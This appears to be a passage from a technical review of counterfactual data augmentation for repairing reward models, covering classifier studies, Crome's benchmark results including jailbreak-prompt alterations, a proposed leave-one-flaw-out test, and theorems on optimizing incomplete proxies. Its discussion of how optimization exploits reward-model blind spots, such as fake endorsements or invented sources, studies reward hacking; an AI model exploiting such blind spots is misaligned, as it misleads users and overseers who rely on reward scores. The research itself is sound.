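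Three types of edit had enough examples for training. For each, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a pretrained network, on 700 original examples and 700 edited ones. The baseline was RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. A test set is "aligned" if its edits are the type used in training (in bold below) and "unaligned" otherwise.

| Edits in the test set | Ordinary data | Lexical edits | Insert edits | Resemantic edits |
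|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 75.2% | **79.7%** | 67.8% | 77.1% |
| Insert | 74.9% | 68.6% | **79.3%** | 76.4% |
| Resemantic | 76.8% | 71.5% | 70.5% | **75.3%** |
| Quantifier | 74.4% | 69.9% | 66.3% | 71.3% |
| Negation | 69.3% | 66.0% | 55.0% | 66.8% |
| Delete | 65.8% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

Training on edits lowered accuracy in 11 of the 15 unaligned comparisons. The largest drop was 14 points, for a model trained on insertions and tested on negation, although that test set had only 80 examples. Models trained on resemantic edits did best on other edit types, probably because replacing a phrase can include replacing a single word.

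Results in the appendix make the harm look less certain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, the edits raised average accuracy in 11 of the 15 unaligned comparisons. They also trained on 7,000 examples, only a tenth of them edits. Another experiment used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with 683 edits among 9,427 training examples. The table shows the average changes compared with ordinary data, in percentage points.

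| Experiment | Aligned tests | Unaligned tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 1,400 examples, one sample | +2.5 | −3.5 |
| Inference, 1,400 examples, five samples | +5.3 | +1.2 |
| Inference, 7,000 examples, a tenth edited | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| BoolQ, 9,427 examples, 7% edited | +9.5 | +5.2 |

In every experiment, the edits helped most with their own type. Their effect on other types ranged from moderate harm to about half the gain on their own type. The last two rows are probably the better guide to methods such as Crome, which mix edited pairs with natural ones. Even in those rows, some of the gain on other types may come from models learning more generally that small changes can matter, since every test set contained edited examples.

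Joshi and He found that a wider variety of edits helped. They kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, and accuracy rose on MNLI, an inference dataset with text from other sources. More edits from the same crowd workers were less useful. Edited data beat ordinary data on MNLI below about 2,000 examples, but ordinary data did better above that. On a separate test of the BoolQ models, adding more edited data made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to a few kinds of edit.

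### Edited data against the same amount of ordinary data

Huang and colleagues had already made a broader comparison using all the available edits. They trained RoBERTa on three sets of inference examples: 1,700 originals plus their edited versions (8,300 in total), the 1,700 originals alone, and 8,300 ordinary examples. Training with the edits gave higher accuracy on MNLI than training on the originals alone, but no higher than training on 8,300 ordinary examples.

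One reason may be that minimal edits repeat most of the original text. The edited dataset contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary dataset of the same size and 21,500 in the originals alone.

Training with edits hurt performance on one set of challenge examples, which add "and false is not true" to a hypothesis. This introduces a negation word without changing the hypothesis's meaning. The model trained with edits did worse on these examples than both of the other models, including the one trained on a fifth as much data.

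*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later compared equal amounts of edited and ordinary data on several pretrained networks. The table shows average accuracy on five outside inference tests, then accuracy on the negation test alone. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Network | Outside tests, ordinary data | Outside tests, edited data | Negation, ordinary data | Negation, edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
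| BERT | 52.4% | 52.7% | 41.0% | 35.4% |
| RoBERTa | 64.7% | 63.8% | 52.5% | 45.8% |
| Sentence-BERT | 50.9% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.1% |

The averages are nearly equal, but accuracy on negation falls by 6 to 10 points. Joshi and He found that crowd workers often create a contradiction by adding a word like "not". The edited data therefore links negation words to contradiction even more strongly than ordinary data does, which likely explains the drop. On examples where that link is misleading, training on the edited data lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% in one test and from 63.3% to 55.7% in another.

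An oracle could create the same problem in a reward model. For instance, if the oracle usually makes answers inaccurate by adding an overconfident sentence, the reward model may learn to penalize confident sentences instead of errors. Crome's mix of better and worse rewrites would not prevent this, because the overconfident sentences would appear only in the worse ones.

### Adding noise to edited and unedited words

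Results on film reviews were more favorable. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, start from a simple account of why a model relies on spurious features at all. Suppose a label depends only on a causal feature x₁, with weight a, while a spurious feature x₂ has correlation ρ with x₁. If both features have variance 1 and the model sees x₁ with added noise of variance s², linear regression gives the weights

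$$w_1 = \frac{a(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2+s^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{a\rho s^2}{1-\rho^2+s^2}.$$

When the causal feature is measured without noise, the spurious feature gets no weight. With a = 1, ρ = 0.6 and s² = 0.64, the causal feature gets a weight of 0.5 and the spurious feature gets 0.3, because the spurious feature helps the model estimate the causal feature from a noisy measurement. Adding noise of variance 1 to the spurious feature changes the weights to about 0.56 and 0.13.

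This suggests a way to test whether the words that people edit are the causal ones. If they are, replacing them with random words in the training data should reduce accuracy on other kinds of text, while replacing the unedited words should reduce it less or even raise it. The researchers trained classifiers on film reviews altered in this way, then tested them on film reviews and on Yelp reviews of businesses. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when random words replace all the edited words or all the unedited words.

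| Classifier | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Edited | −11 | −28.7 |
| Support vector machine | Unedited | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | Unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The results fit the prediction, and words selected automatically from a model's attention or gradients did not show the same pattern. So people seem to have picked out words whose meaning carries over to other kinds of review. But BERT also lost 13.6 points on Yelp when random words replaced the unedited text, so that text may have contained useful information too. (Random words also make a review harder to read, which could explain some of the loss.)

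In this task, BERT was also more accurate when trained on edited data than on the same amount of ordinary data. With 3,400 training reviews, edited data raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 83.3% on Amazon reviews, from 72.6% to 82.8% on Twitter posts and from 84.3% to 86.6% on Yelp.

The method may suit sentiment better than inference because sentiment labels depend mostly on opinion words, which are also the words editors change. In the toy model, m is probably high for sentiment. An inference label can depend on a verb, a number, a place or a negation, and a minimal edit usually changes only one of them.

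The gains on Yelp and Twitter are also not evidence about unedited features, because only the subject matter changed between training and testing. Opinion words were edited in training and still determined the label in testing. For a reward model, the equivalent would be training on wrong doses in answers about human medicine and testing on wrong doses in answers about pets. Detecting an invented citation would require transfer to a type of flaw that was never edited in training.

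### Wider ranges of edits

One possible solution to narrow edits is to generate more varied ones. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, did this for question answering without choosing the types of edit in advance. Given a question, their system retrieves passages containing plausible but different answers, then writes a new question for each answer. For example, a question about the captain of Richmond Football Club can become one about the captain of its women's team or its captain in 1998. Six other models then answer each new question, and the system keeps the question only if at least five give the intended answer.

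The researchers added 90,000 such examples to 90,000 original ones. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 42.9% on biomedical questions and from 50.6% to 53.4% on questions that require combining facts. Accuracy on the original dataset fell from 70.9% to 70.2%. Adding 90,000 questions generated from random passages lowered biomedical accuracy to 32.6%, so the amount of data alone can't explain the gain.

They also tested transfer between two kinds of edit. A "reference" edit changes what the question is about, such as which team, and a "predicate" edit changes what it asks, such as who captains the team or who wears number 9. The table shows how often a model that answered the original question correctly also answered the edited one correctly. The last two columns use pairs with human-written questions.

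| Training data | Reference edits | Predicate edits | Adversarial questions | QUOREF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 64.7% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 44.9% |
| With reference edits | 77.6% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 40.5% |
| With predicate edits | 73.3% | 63.1% | 63.6% | 43.1% |
| With all edits | 76.2% | 66.1% | 64.5% | 48.9% |

In the first two columns, about two-thirds of the gain from one kind of edit carried over to the other. Paranjape and colleagues contrast this with Joshi and He's findings and conclude that training on one kind of edit does not hurt performance on another. But the same system wrote the edited questions for both training and these two tests, so the models may have partly learned that system's style. On the questions written by people, training on reference edits alone lowered consistency by more than four points. Only the full range of edits improved all four results, though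 it also included more examples (90,000 compared with 52,000).

Two later studies also suggest that variety helps. In *CATfOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) had several language models write new questions and answers, and more diverse ones were associated with larger gains on other question-answering datasets. Qiu and colleagues raised the number of edits per inference example from one to four, and average accuracy on the outside tests rose from 58.6% to 64.5%. The training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, but training on 20,000 ordinary examples gave only 61.2%. Nearly all of the advantage over ordinary examples came from one test, on which models do worse if they rely on words shared by the premise and hypothesis.

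Changing the training loss can also help. Qiu and colleagues add a loss that compares each text with its edited version and with unrelated texts that have other labels. Unrelated texts differ in many features, which encourages the model to keep using features that the edits never change. With this loss, RoBERTa trained on edited data scored 66.8% on the outside tests and 55.2% on negation, both above its results with ordinary data. Natural pairs may help reward models in a similar way, since they also differ in many attributes at once.

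### From classifiers to reward models

The main reason to expect less harm in reward models is that an unedited attribute is the same in both responses of a preference pair and cancels out, so edits can harm what the model learns about it only indirectly.

Larger pretrained models may change the results in either direction. Joshi and He found that edits raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text, and they suggest that stronger models can already learn rare but useful features from ordinary examples. A reward model with billions of parameters may likewise need edits less. It may also already be able to detect an invented citation, so a few edits of other kinds might be enough to train it to penalize such errors. Experiments on much smaller networks don't establish either possibility.

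Recent tests on large models are scarce. Qiu and colleagues tested only moderately sized networks and left larger ones to future work. Kehelella and Dutta (2026) write in *CoffeQA* that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models has received limited attention. They trained small T5 and Qwen2.5 models to imitate larger ones, using passages edited to support a different answer. With 32 pairs, this raised T5's exact-match accuracy on a trivia dataset by an average of 8.8 points. Every edit replaced one name, date or number with another, and they did not test other kinds of edit separately.

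Language models make varied edits much cheaper to produce, but the edits often fail. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human and automatic edits for detecting sexism and hate speech. Human edits worked best overall, closely followed by ChatGPT's, while two weaker models often changed too little to justify the new label. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models' English edits changed a classifier's prediction about 90% of the time for topic identification, but only 43% to 51% of the time for inference. Some of those failures may be classifier errors, but they also found that flawed edits limited the gains from training on them. Today's best models would probably do better, though subtle flaws in long answers are also harder to write than changes to a single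 sentence.

Crome chooses attributes separately for each prompt, which should give a much wider range of edits than crowd workers produce, since they tend to fall back on a few habits. The experiments on variety suggest that this should help with unlisted flaws, provided that the lists don't all leave out the same ones. They don't show how much, because Joshi and He's six types describe how the wording changed, not what was wrong with the result. A lexical edit and an inserted phrase can create the same factual error, so a model may generalize between those two types more easily than from factual errors to insults.

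A reward model's score also depends on how it weighs flaws against each other. Suppose a reward model gives correct dates a weight of 1 and genuine sources a weight of 2. It prefers an answer with a wrong date and genuine sources to one with the right date and an invented source. If training on date edits raises the weight on dates to 3, the preference reverses, even though the weight on sources hasn't changed. Pairs that differ only in their sources would not detect this, so a full test of held-out flaws would also need pairs in which an edited flaw competes with an unedited one.

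## Do repaired reward models notice flaws that were not in the training pairs?

When researchers report that a repaired reward model generalizes, they may mean that it ignores harmless changes it never trained on, such as extra quotation marks, or that it notices flaws it never trained on, such as an invented citation. A model can do one without the other, and most published evidence is about harmless changes.

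### Harmless changes outside the training data

Crome's main test of this kind is reWordBench, which alters RewardBench pairs in ways that should not change which response is better. The benchmark was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and reported results for 23 alterations, none of which Crome trains on directly.

With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the starting model, Crome's pairwise model was more accurate than RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations. The table gives some of the differences in percentage points.

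| Alteration | Crome minus RRM |
|---|---|
| Four jailbreak prompts | +50.7, +50.1, +28.0, +1.8 |
| Swapping the formats of two math answers | +24.5 |
| Typing errors | +6.4 |
| Paraphrasing | +5.6 |
| Extra quotation marks | +4.9 |
| Renaming variables and removing spaces in code | −0.6 |
| Adding the other answer's code at the end | −31.1 |
| Average of all 23 | +9.1 |

A jailbreak prompt is text placed before a dangerous question to get a chatbot to answer it. Three of these prompts account for about three-fifths of the average gain, and the median gain is only 5.6 points. Crome already led RRM by 12.4 points on unaltered safety questions, so some of its lead on the jailbreak prompts may not come from ignoring the added text.

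The same caution applies to the average, because a model that ranks more of the original pairs correctly will usually rank more of the altered ones correctly too. Srivastava and colleagues also report that, among the pairwise models, Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy between RewardBench and reWordBench, RRM lost 21.5% and the plain model lost 21.8%. By this measure, Crome is only slightly better than the other two at ignoring the alterations.

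The large drop comes from an alteration that appends the wrong answer's code to the correct code, and vice versa. A Python function stops when it reaches its return statement, so the added code never runs and the ranking should stay the same. But both answers now contain the same two pieces of code in a different order, so a model has to identify which piece runs. This tests whether the model understands code at least as much as whether it ignores a harmless change. The drop is probably not specific to one training run, since Crome also scored 17.7 points below RRM on this alteration when Gemma-3-27B-IT replaced Gemini as the oracle.

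Other starting models give a different picture.

| Starting model and type | Alterations improved | Average | Swapped math formats | Added code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 21 of 23 | +9.1 | +24.5 | −31.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 15 of 23 | +3.9 | +17.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 16 of 23 | +3.0 | +15.2 | +19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 21 of 23 | +8.4 | +24.6 | +5.2 |
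| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 19 of 23 | +5.0 | +13.7 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 18 of 23 | +5.4 | +18.5 | −3.7 |

(The paper labels the second average +5.2, but the 23 differences in its figure average +3.9.)

Crome beat RRM by a wide margin on swapped math formats in all six comparisons, but it never beat RRM on renamed variables. Its results relative to RRM ranged from a large loss to a large gain on added code, and from +28.0 to −12.7 on one of the jailbreak prompts. Crome therefore seems to help reward models ignore some changes they were not trained on, but which ones depends heavily on the starting model.

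Crome also has a large lead over RRM on pairs where the correct answer is much shorter, as described earlier, and this lead hardly depends on how much shorter the answer is. When the correct answer had to be at least 20 tokens shorter, instead of 100, RRM ranked 68.60% of pairs correctly and Crome 83.08%. Part of this lead may come from Crome's edits for conciseness, and part from dangerous requests, where the correct answer is often a short refusal and Crome does well anyway.

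### Listed and unlisted biases

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) allows a more direct comparison between training on the tested biases and training on other data. It introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark covering 12 biases, nine of which apply to reward models. For most of these, a language model removes the biased feature from the better response and adds it to the worse one. The benchmark then measures how many of a model's correct judgments become wrong.

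The researchers trained reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B with the same loss but different data. One dataset contained new rejected responses that displayed the benchmark's biases. Another, OffsetBias, contains rejected responses that look good but have serious errors, and its developers did not design it around those biases.

| Data added to the ordinary pairs | Correct judgments that became wrong |
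|---|---|
| None | 33.3% |
| OffsetBias | 29.6% |
| Responses showing the tested biases | 14.4% |

Training on the OffsetBias data produced about a fifth of the improvement that training on the targeted data did. This suggests that most of the benefit came from training on the listed features, but the fraction is only a rough guide because the two datasets differ in more than their biases.

The targeted training may also have overcorrected, teaching the model to count the biased features against a response. A model that ignored those features would be equally accurate on the original and rewritten pairs. With the study's preferred loss, which compares the chosen response with several rejected ones at once, accuracy was 75.5% on the original pairs and 80.5% on the rewritten ones. The rewrites might also have raised accuracy by making some of the worse responses easier to spot.

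The new rejected responses for most of the biases also contained subtle errors. After training on these responses with the ordinary loss, the model's accuracy on the original pairs fell from 77.0% to 75.9%, and its scores on four general benchmarks changed by −1.0 to +2.2 points. Accuracy on the original pairs should have risen if the training had made the model better at detecting errors in general.

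### Crome's results by type of flaw

RewardBench 2 says more about flaws, because it reports separate scores for different abilities. Srivastava and colleagues give these results for Crome.

| Category | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.74% | 55.79% | 65.26% |
| Precise instruction-following | 33.75% | 37.50% | 31.87% |
| Math | 63.93% | 66.12% | 61.75% |
| Safety | 54.89% | 57.33% | 66.67% |
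| Focus | 58.59% | 75.15% | 73.94% |
| Ties | 77.94% | 79.90% | 81.86% |
| Overall | 57.97% | 61.97% | 63.56% |

Crome did much better than the plain model on factuality and safety, but slightly worse on precise instruction-following and math. The last two categories have only 160 and 183 prompts, so the declines amount to three and four prompts. Chance could easily produce differences this small, so they don't show that Crome damages these abilities, but there is no sign that it improves them either.

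One explanation is that Crome helps with the kinds of flaws its edits cover. Most of the printed lists from Gemini include accuracy, so Crome probably trained on many factual errors. It may have trained on fewer violations of exact demands, such as the word limit in the JavaScript example.

The math result is harder to explain this way, since a wrong calculation is a kind of inaccuracy. Crome gained 8.5 points over the plain model on the Reasoning section of the first RewardBench, but that section also contains code, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have been better at inserting false statements than subtle mathematical errors.

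RRM's factuality score fell three points, which fits the earlier concern that swapping prompts could teach a model to give truth less weight. Crome also uses ties on unrelated questions, but its edits for accuracy may have more than offset any such effect.

The earlier control with five fixed, usually spurious attributes comes a little closer to testing unlisted flaws, because RewardBench mostly tests things other than those attributes. The labels in the paper's figure are ambiguous, but they most likely mean that Crome scored 4.6 points above this control overall, with gaps of 7.1 on Chat Hard and 7.4 on Safety. The control would then be about 2 points above the plain model. If the labels instead give the control's gains over the plain model, the control would be 4.6 points above the plain model and Crome about 2 points above the control.

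Some improvement came without deliberate edits to causal attributes. This could be transfer to unedited flaws, or it could come from the neutral pairs or training on Gemini's writing. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided which response was better when two differed in, say, their use of emoji.

### Why these are not tests of held-out flaws

To test a held-out flaw, researchers need to know that no training edit introduced or removed it. Crome's lists contain roughly 300,000 entries in total, and Srivastava and colleagues don't report how often each type of flaw occurs among them. The lists certainly include factual errors, and when the researchers checked refusals, they found that some edits changed how responses handled dangerous requests. Instruction-following probably appears on some lists too, so each RewardBench 2 category may mix flaws that Crome trained on with flaws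 that it didn't.

RewardExplainer's gain on broken reasoning comes closer to testing whether a repaired model notices flaws that were not in its training pairs, because its edits targeted only style. However, the gain amounted to just seven test pairs. DynaCF, from Liu and colleagues, edits surface features and reports results on general benchmarks, which can't separate flaws that were in the training pairs from those that weren't.

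### How to run a leave-one-flaw-out test

Researchers could settle the matter with a fairly simple experiment:

1. Sort the training edits into broad families, such as wrong facts, invented sources, missing steps and insults.
2. Remove one family, replace it with the same number of edits from the others, and train a reward model.
3. Train another model on edits from every family, and a control on the same total number of pairs with ordinary preference pairs in place of the edits.
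4. Test all three on pairs that differ only in the removed flaw, then repeat the process for each family.

The table shows three possible outcomes when the removed family is invented sources. The numbers are hypothetical, and each is the percentage of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer with genuine sources.

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Ordinary pairs only | Every family except invented sources | Every family |
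|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Patching | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Harm | 60% | 50% | 80% |

The last column is the same in every row, so a study that tests only the fully repaired model can't tell the three outcomes apart. The middle column provides the missing information. Writing A for accuracy on the removed flaw, the share of the benefit that transfers is

$$\frac{A_{\text{without}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}},$$

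which is 100% for full transfer, 0% for patching and −50% for harm in this example.

The control matters because ordinary pairs may already contain invented sources, and almost any extra data might help. In the classifier experiments, edited data often worked better than a smaller ordinary dataset, but not better than one of equal size.

The families of flaws also need to be broad, because a model that trains on wrong doses and then notices wrong dates has generalized only a little. Ideally, people or a different language model would write the test flaws, so that the reward model can't succeed by recognizing patterns in the oracle's writing. For Crome, researchers would also have to remove the held-out flaw from the tied pairs on unrelated questions.

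Cost should not be a serious obstacle. At the earlier estimate of about $300 per training run, one run for each of the ten held-out families and the two comparison models would total about $3,600, plus the test pairs and any repeated runs. All of these runs could use the existing edits.

### Experiments that held out a type of error

Such tests are uncommon even in neighboring fields. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that check a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. It reports that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

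Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did hold out a type of error from training in *AgentRobustBench*, but they studied language models that use software tools, not reward models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on examples with typical problems, such as typos in the user's request or two tools with the same name. They then tested it on misleading information about the tools, such as a slow or expensive tool whose name ends in "Fast".

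| Training examples | Accuracy with misleading tool information |
|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 18.8% |
| Other kinds of problem | 23.0% |
| Other kinds and misleading tool information | 30.3% |

Training on other problems raised accuracy by 4.2 points, and including the tested problem in a training set of the same size added another 7.3, so about 37% of the total gain transferred from other problems. However, a model that picks a tool for its name is relying on a spurious attribute, so this result is closer to ignoring a new harmless feature than to noticing a new flaw.

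Another of their results shows that transfer can be shallower than it looks. They trained the model on all three kinds of problem they could write into static examples, then tested it on tools that failed while running, such as by timing out. These failures lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 31.5 points and the new model's by 23.1, about 27% less.

Most of the improvement came from the model trying again more often. It gave up without another tool call in about 240 cases, down from 380, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. A reward model could similarly improve on an unfamiliar flaw through a general tendency, such as giving lower scores to anything that looks edited, without recognizing the flaw.

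The closest test on a reward model is in *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026). PAIR scores each step an agent takes, using the internal activations of the agent's own language model. The researchers corrupted earlier steps with four types of error and trained part of PAIR on three types at a time. They report the probability that PAIR scores a correct step above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance.

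| Held-out error in an earlier step | Incorrect steps in the test | Trained without this type | Trained with all four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 54 | 0.906 | 0.926 |
| Misread tool output | 52 | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| Misused tool | 22 | 0.851 | 0.875 |
| Outdated information | 10 | 0.874 | 0.892 |

Leaving out one type of error lowered the score by at most 0.025, and leaving out two of the four lowered it by at most 0.032. These small drops suggest nearly full transfer, but the experiment's design makes that uncertain. The held-out error is in a step before the one PAIR scores, so the experiment tests whether the scores stay reliable after an unfamiliar mistake. The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote all four types of error. There was also no comparison with a model trained without any corrupted steps, which might have scored almost as well.

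PAIR may have been trained on the held-out errors. Its training has two stages, and only the second left out an error type. According to the main text, the first stage used only clean data, but the appendix describes using both clean and corrupted data.

Other studies vary the training errors without fully separating them from the test errors. *SynClaimEval* (2025) trained models to check claims against long documents. Training on several types of error generally gave better results than training only on claims that the document can't confirm. This supports using varied edits, but the extra types may have helped only because they matched more of the errors in the test.

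*SAFE* (2026) reports a related result for a model that verifies reasoning steps. Adding difficult cases found by analyzing failures improved results by an average of 2.9 points over training on artificially inserted errors alone. The inserted errors apparently did not include some of the mistakes that language models make on their own, so a test that uses only inserted flaws could be too easy.

Evidence from robotics on the source of training errors is more encouraging. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) trained reward models for a robot arm on failures from four sources, including videos of human hands and computer simulations. When they used these models to train a real robot on three tasks, its average success rate was between 60% and 73%, compared with 40% for the original reward model. So failures can be useful training data even if they look different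 from the ones the robot will produce. However, the tasks were the same in training and testing, and the researchers did not leave any type of failure out of the training data to test on later.

### Distinguishing a real decline from chance

A leave-one-flaw-out test would produce many small comparisons, and some would show a decline by chance. *Reward Auditor*, from Zang and colleagues, provides a way to handle this. They designed it to measure how harmless changes affect a reward model, but most of the method also works for comparing two models.

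For each preference pair, let M be the Bradley–Terry probability of the better response, and let M′ be the same probability after the change. For N pairs, the method takes the differences ΔMᵢ = Mᵢ − M′ᵢ and computes

$$e = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta M)}{\text{sd}(\Delta M)}, \qquad t = e\sqrt{N},$$

where sd is the standard deviation. The effect size e measures how large the decline is relative to its variation between pairs, and t also takes the number of pairs into account.

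To find out whether chance could explain the decline, the method repeatedly flips the signs of randomly chosen differences and recalculates t. If the change had no systematic effect, a rise and a fall of the same size would be equally likely, so flipping signs should make no difference on average. If c of B random versions give a t at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

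Zang and colleagues call a model unsuitable only if p is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05, and e exceeds a margin the user considers tolerable. The margin prevents a tiny decline from counting as a problem just because the test set is large.

Suppose a repaired model's average probability on pairs with a held-out flaw is 0.66, compared with 0.70 for the control, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, giving an effect size of 0.2. With 100 pairs, t is 2.0 and p is about 0.02, so the decline is probably real. With 25 pairs, t is 1.0 and p is about 0.16, so the model would pass the test, but this would be weak evidence that the repair did no harm. Researchers who want to rule out harm should also check that the confidence interval excludes any decline larger than the margin.

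Testing many flaws also makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% even if nothing has changed. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k/10, and treats the k smallest as real declines. Zang and colleagues use a version that sets a looser limit for groups of tests in which real declines seem more common.

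The method was applied to 26 reward models and ten harmless changes, using chat questions from RM-Bench. Only four models showed no significant decline in the probability given to the better response for any of the changes. In the other 22, translating the responses into another language caused a significant decline.

One of these models, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, was trained on the OffsetBias data described above. Making responses longer or more structured did not reduce its confidence in the better one. But translation had an effect size of 0.74, the largest for that change among all 26 models, and adding an irrelevant web link to the prompt had an effect size of 0.53. This pattern is consistent with a repair that worked for some spurious attributes but not others, although the audit didn't test the model before the repair.

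Comparisons between two models must also account for the scale of their scores. On JudgeBiasBench's original pairs, the average gap between the better and worse response was 9.15 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 1.44 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, yet both ranked about 83% of the pairs correctly. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these gaps into probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.81. A repair that only stretched a model's scores would raise its probabilities on the pairs it already ranked correctly, which could look like greater sensitivity to a held-out flaw. Researchers should therefore rescale the scores before comparing probabilities and report how many pairs each model ranks correctly.

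## Does the repair hold when a language model is optimized against the reward model?

Most tests of repaired reward models use pairs of responses chosen in advance. In practice, the highest-scoring responses are the ones that matter, and they are more likely than others to be scored too high. A mistake that affects few test pairs can therefore affect many of the responses that users see.

Suppose that 2% of a language model's responses contain a fake official endorsement, and the reward model always gives these responses the top score. Only about 4% of randomly sampled pairs contain exactly one such response, so the mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most four percentage points. Best-of-N selection, however, picks a response with a fake endorsement whenever at least one of the N responses contains one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98ᴺ, which is 8% for N = 4 and 48% for N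 = 32.

The endorsement raises the score in this example. If the reward model were instead insensitive to endorsements, and they were uncorrelated with anything else that affects the score, 2% of selected responses would contain one at any N. Insensitivity does more damage when a flaw helps a response score well in some other way. For example, a language model that invents a source can give a more specific answer than one that admits it has none.

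Reinforcement learning can amplify a reward model's mistake much further than best-of-N selection. With N = 32, selection can make a response at most 32 times as likely as before, because the response must first be among the 32 samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update builds on the last.

Some scoring errors matter much less than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified language model trained with reinforcement learning, that a wrong score has little effect if the response was very unlikely at the start. An error can even help, because a low score for a common but mediocre response can stop training from settling on it. Ranking accuracy counts all these errors equally. The paper's alternative metrics, which account for harm, typically correlated better with a language model's performance after training,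 though sometimes still weakly. The result about unlikely responses is only limited reassurance about rare flaws, because the maximum starting probability the proof allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when an optimizer's objective leaves out something people care about. They describe the world by L attributes, each with a lower bound. True utility U rises with every attribute, but the optimizer maximizes a proxy that depends on fewer than L of them. The attributes share limited resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another.

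Their first theorem states that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the optimizer could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute and get a higher proxy score.

The second theorem gives a condition under which this is certain to be harmful. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be closed and bounded, ignoring the attributes' lower bounds. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or has utility below u. If this condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, as long as the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

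Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes. To apply it here, let x be the accuracy of an answer and y the quality of its sources, with

$$U = x + y, \qquad 2^x + 2^y \le 20,$$

and suppose the reward model scores only x. The shared resource could be the length of the answer. The table follows an optimizer that lowers y only when it has to.

| Stage | Accuracy (the score) | Sources | True quality |
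|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Further optimization | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| End, if sources can't fall below 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| End, if sources can fall to −10 | 4.32 | −10.00 | −5.68 |

The optimization helps at first because there are resources to spare. After that, each gain in accuracy uses up more sources than the one before. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score would not notice the problem.

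Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. Utility depends on advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the proxy covers two of the four. Whichever two it covers, utility eventually falls below its starting level.

### When the theorem does not apply

Neth points out that the theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bound is low enough. If the example starts at (2, 2) and sources can't fall below 0, quality rises from 4 to 4.25. The theorem's condition also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm in such cases too.

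Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. Some omitted attribute must currently be above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the present one. Fully optimizing the proxy then makes things worse than they are now. With a lower bound of 0, the condition holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). For language models, it is plausible for the sources in a legal brief, since a brief that invents them all is worse than a mediocre one with real sources, but less plausible for the sources in a casual chat about films.

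Neglecting the omitted attribute can also be the right choice. In another of Neth's examples, a unit of the listed attribute adds twice as much true utility as a unit of the omitted one, and gaining a unit of either means giving up a unit of the other. Putting all resources into the listed attribute then maximizes both the proxy and true utility.

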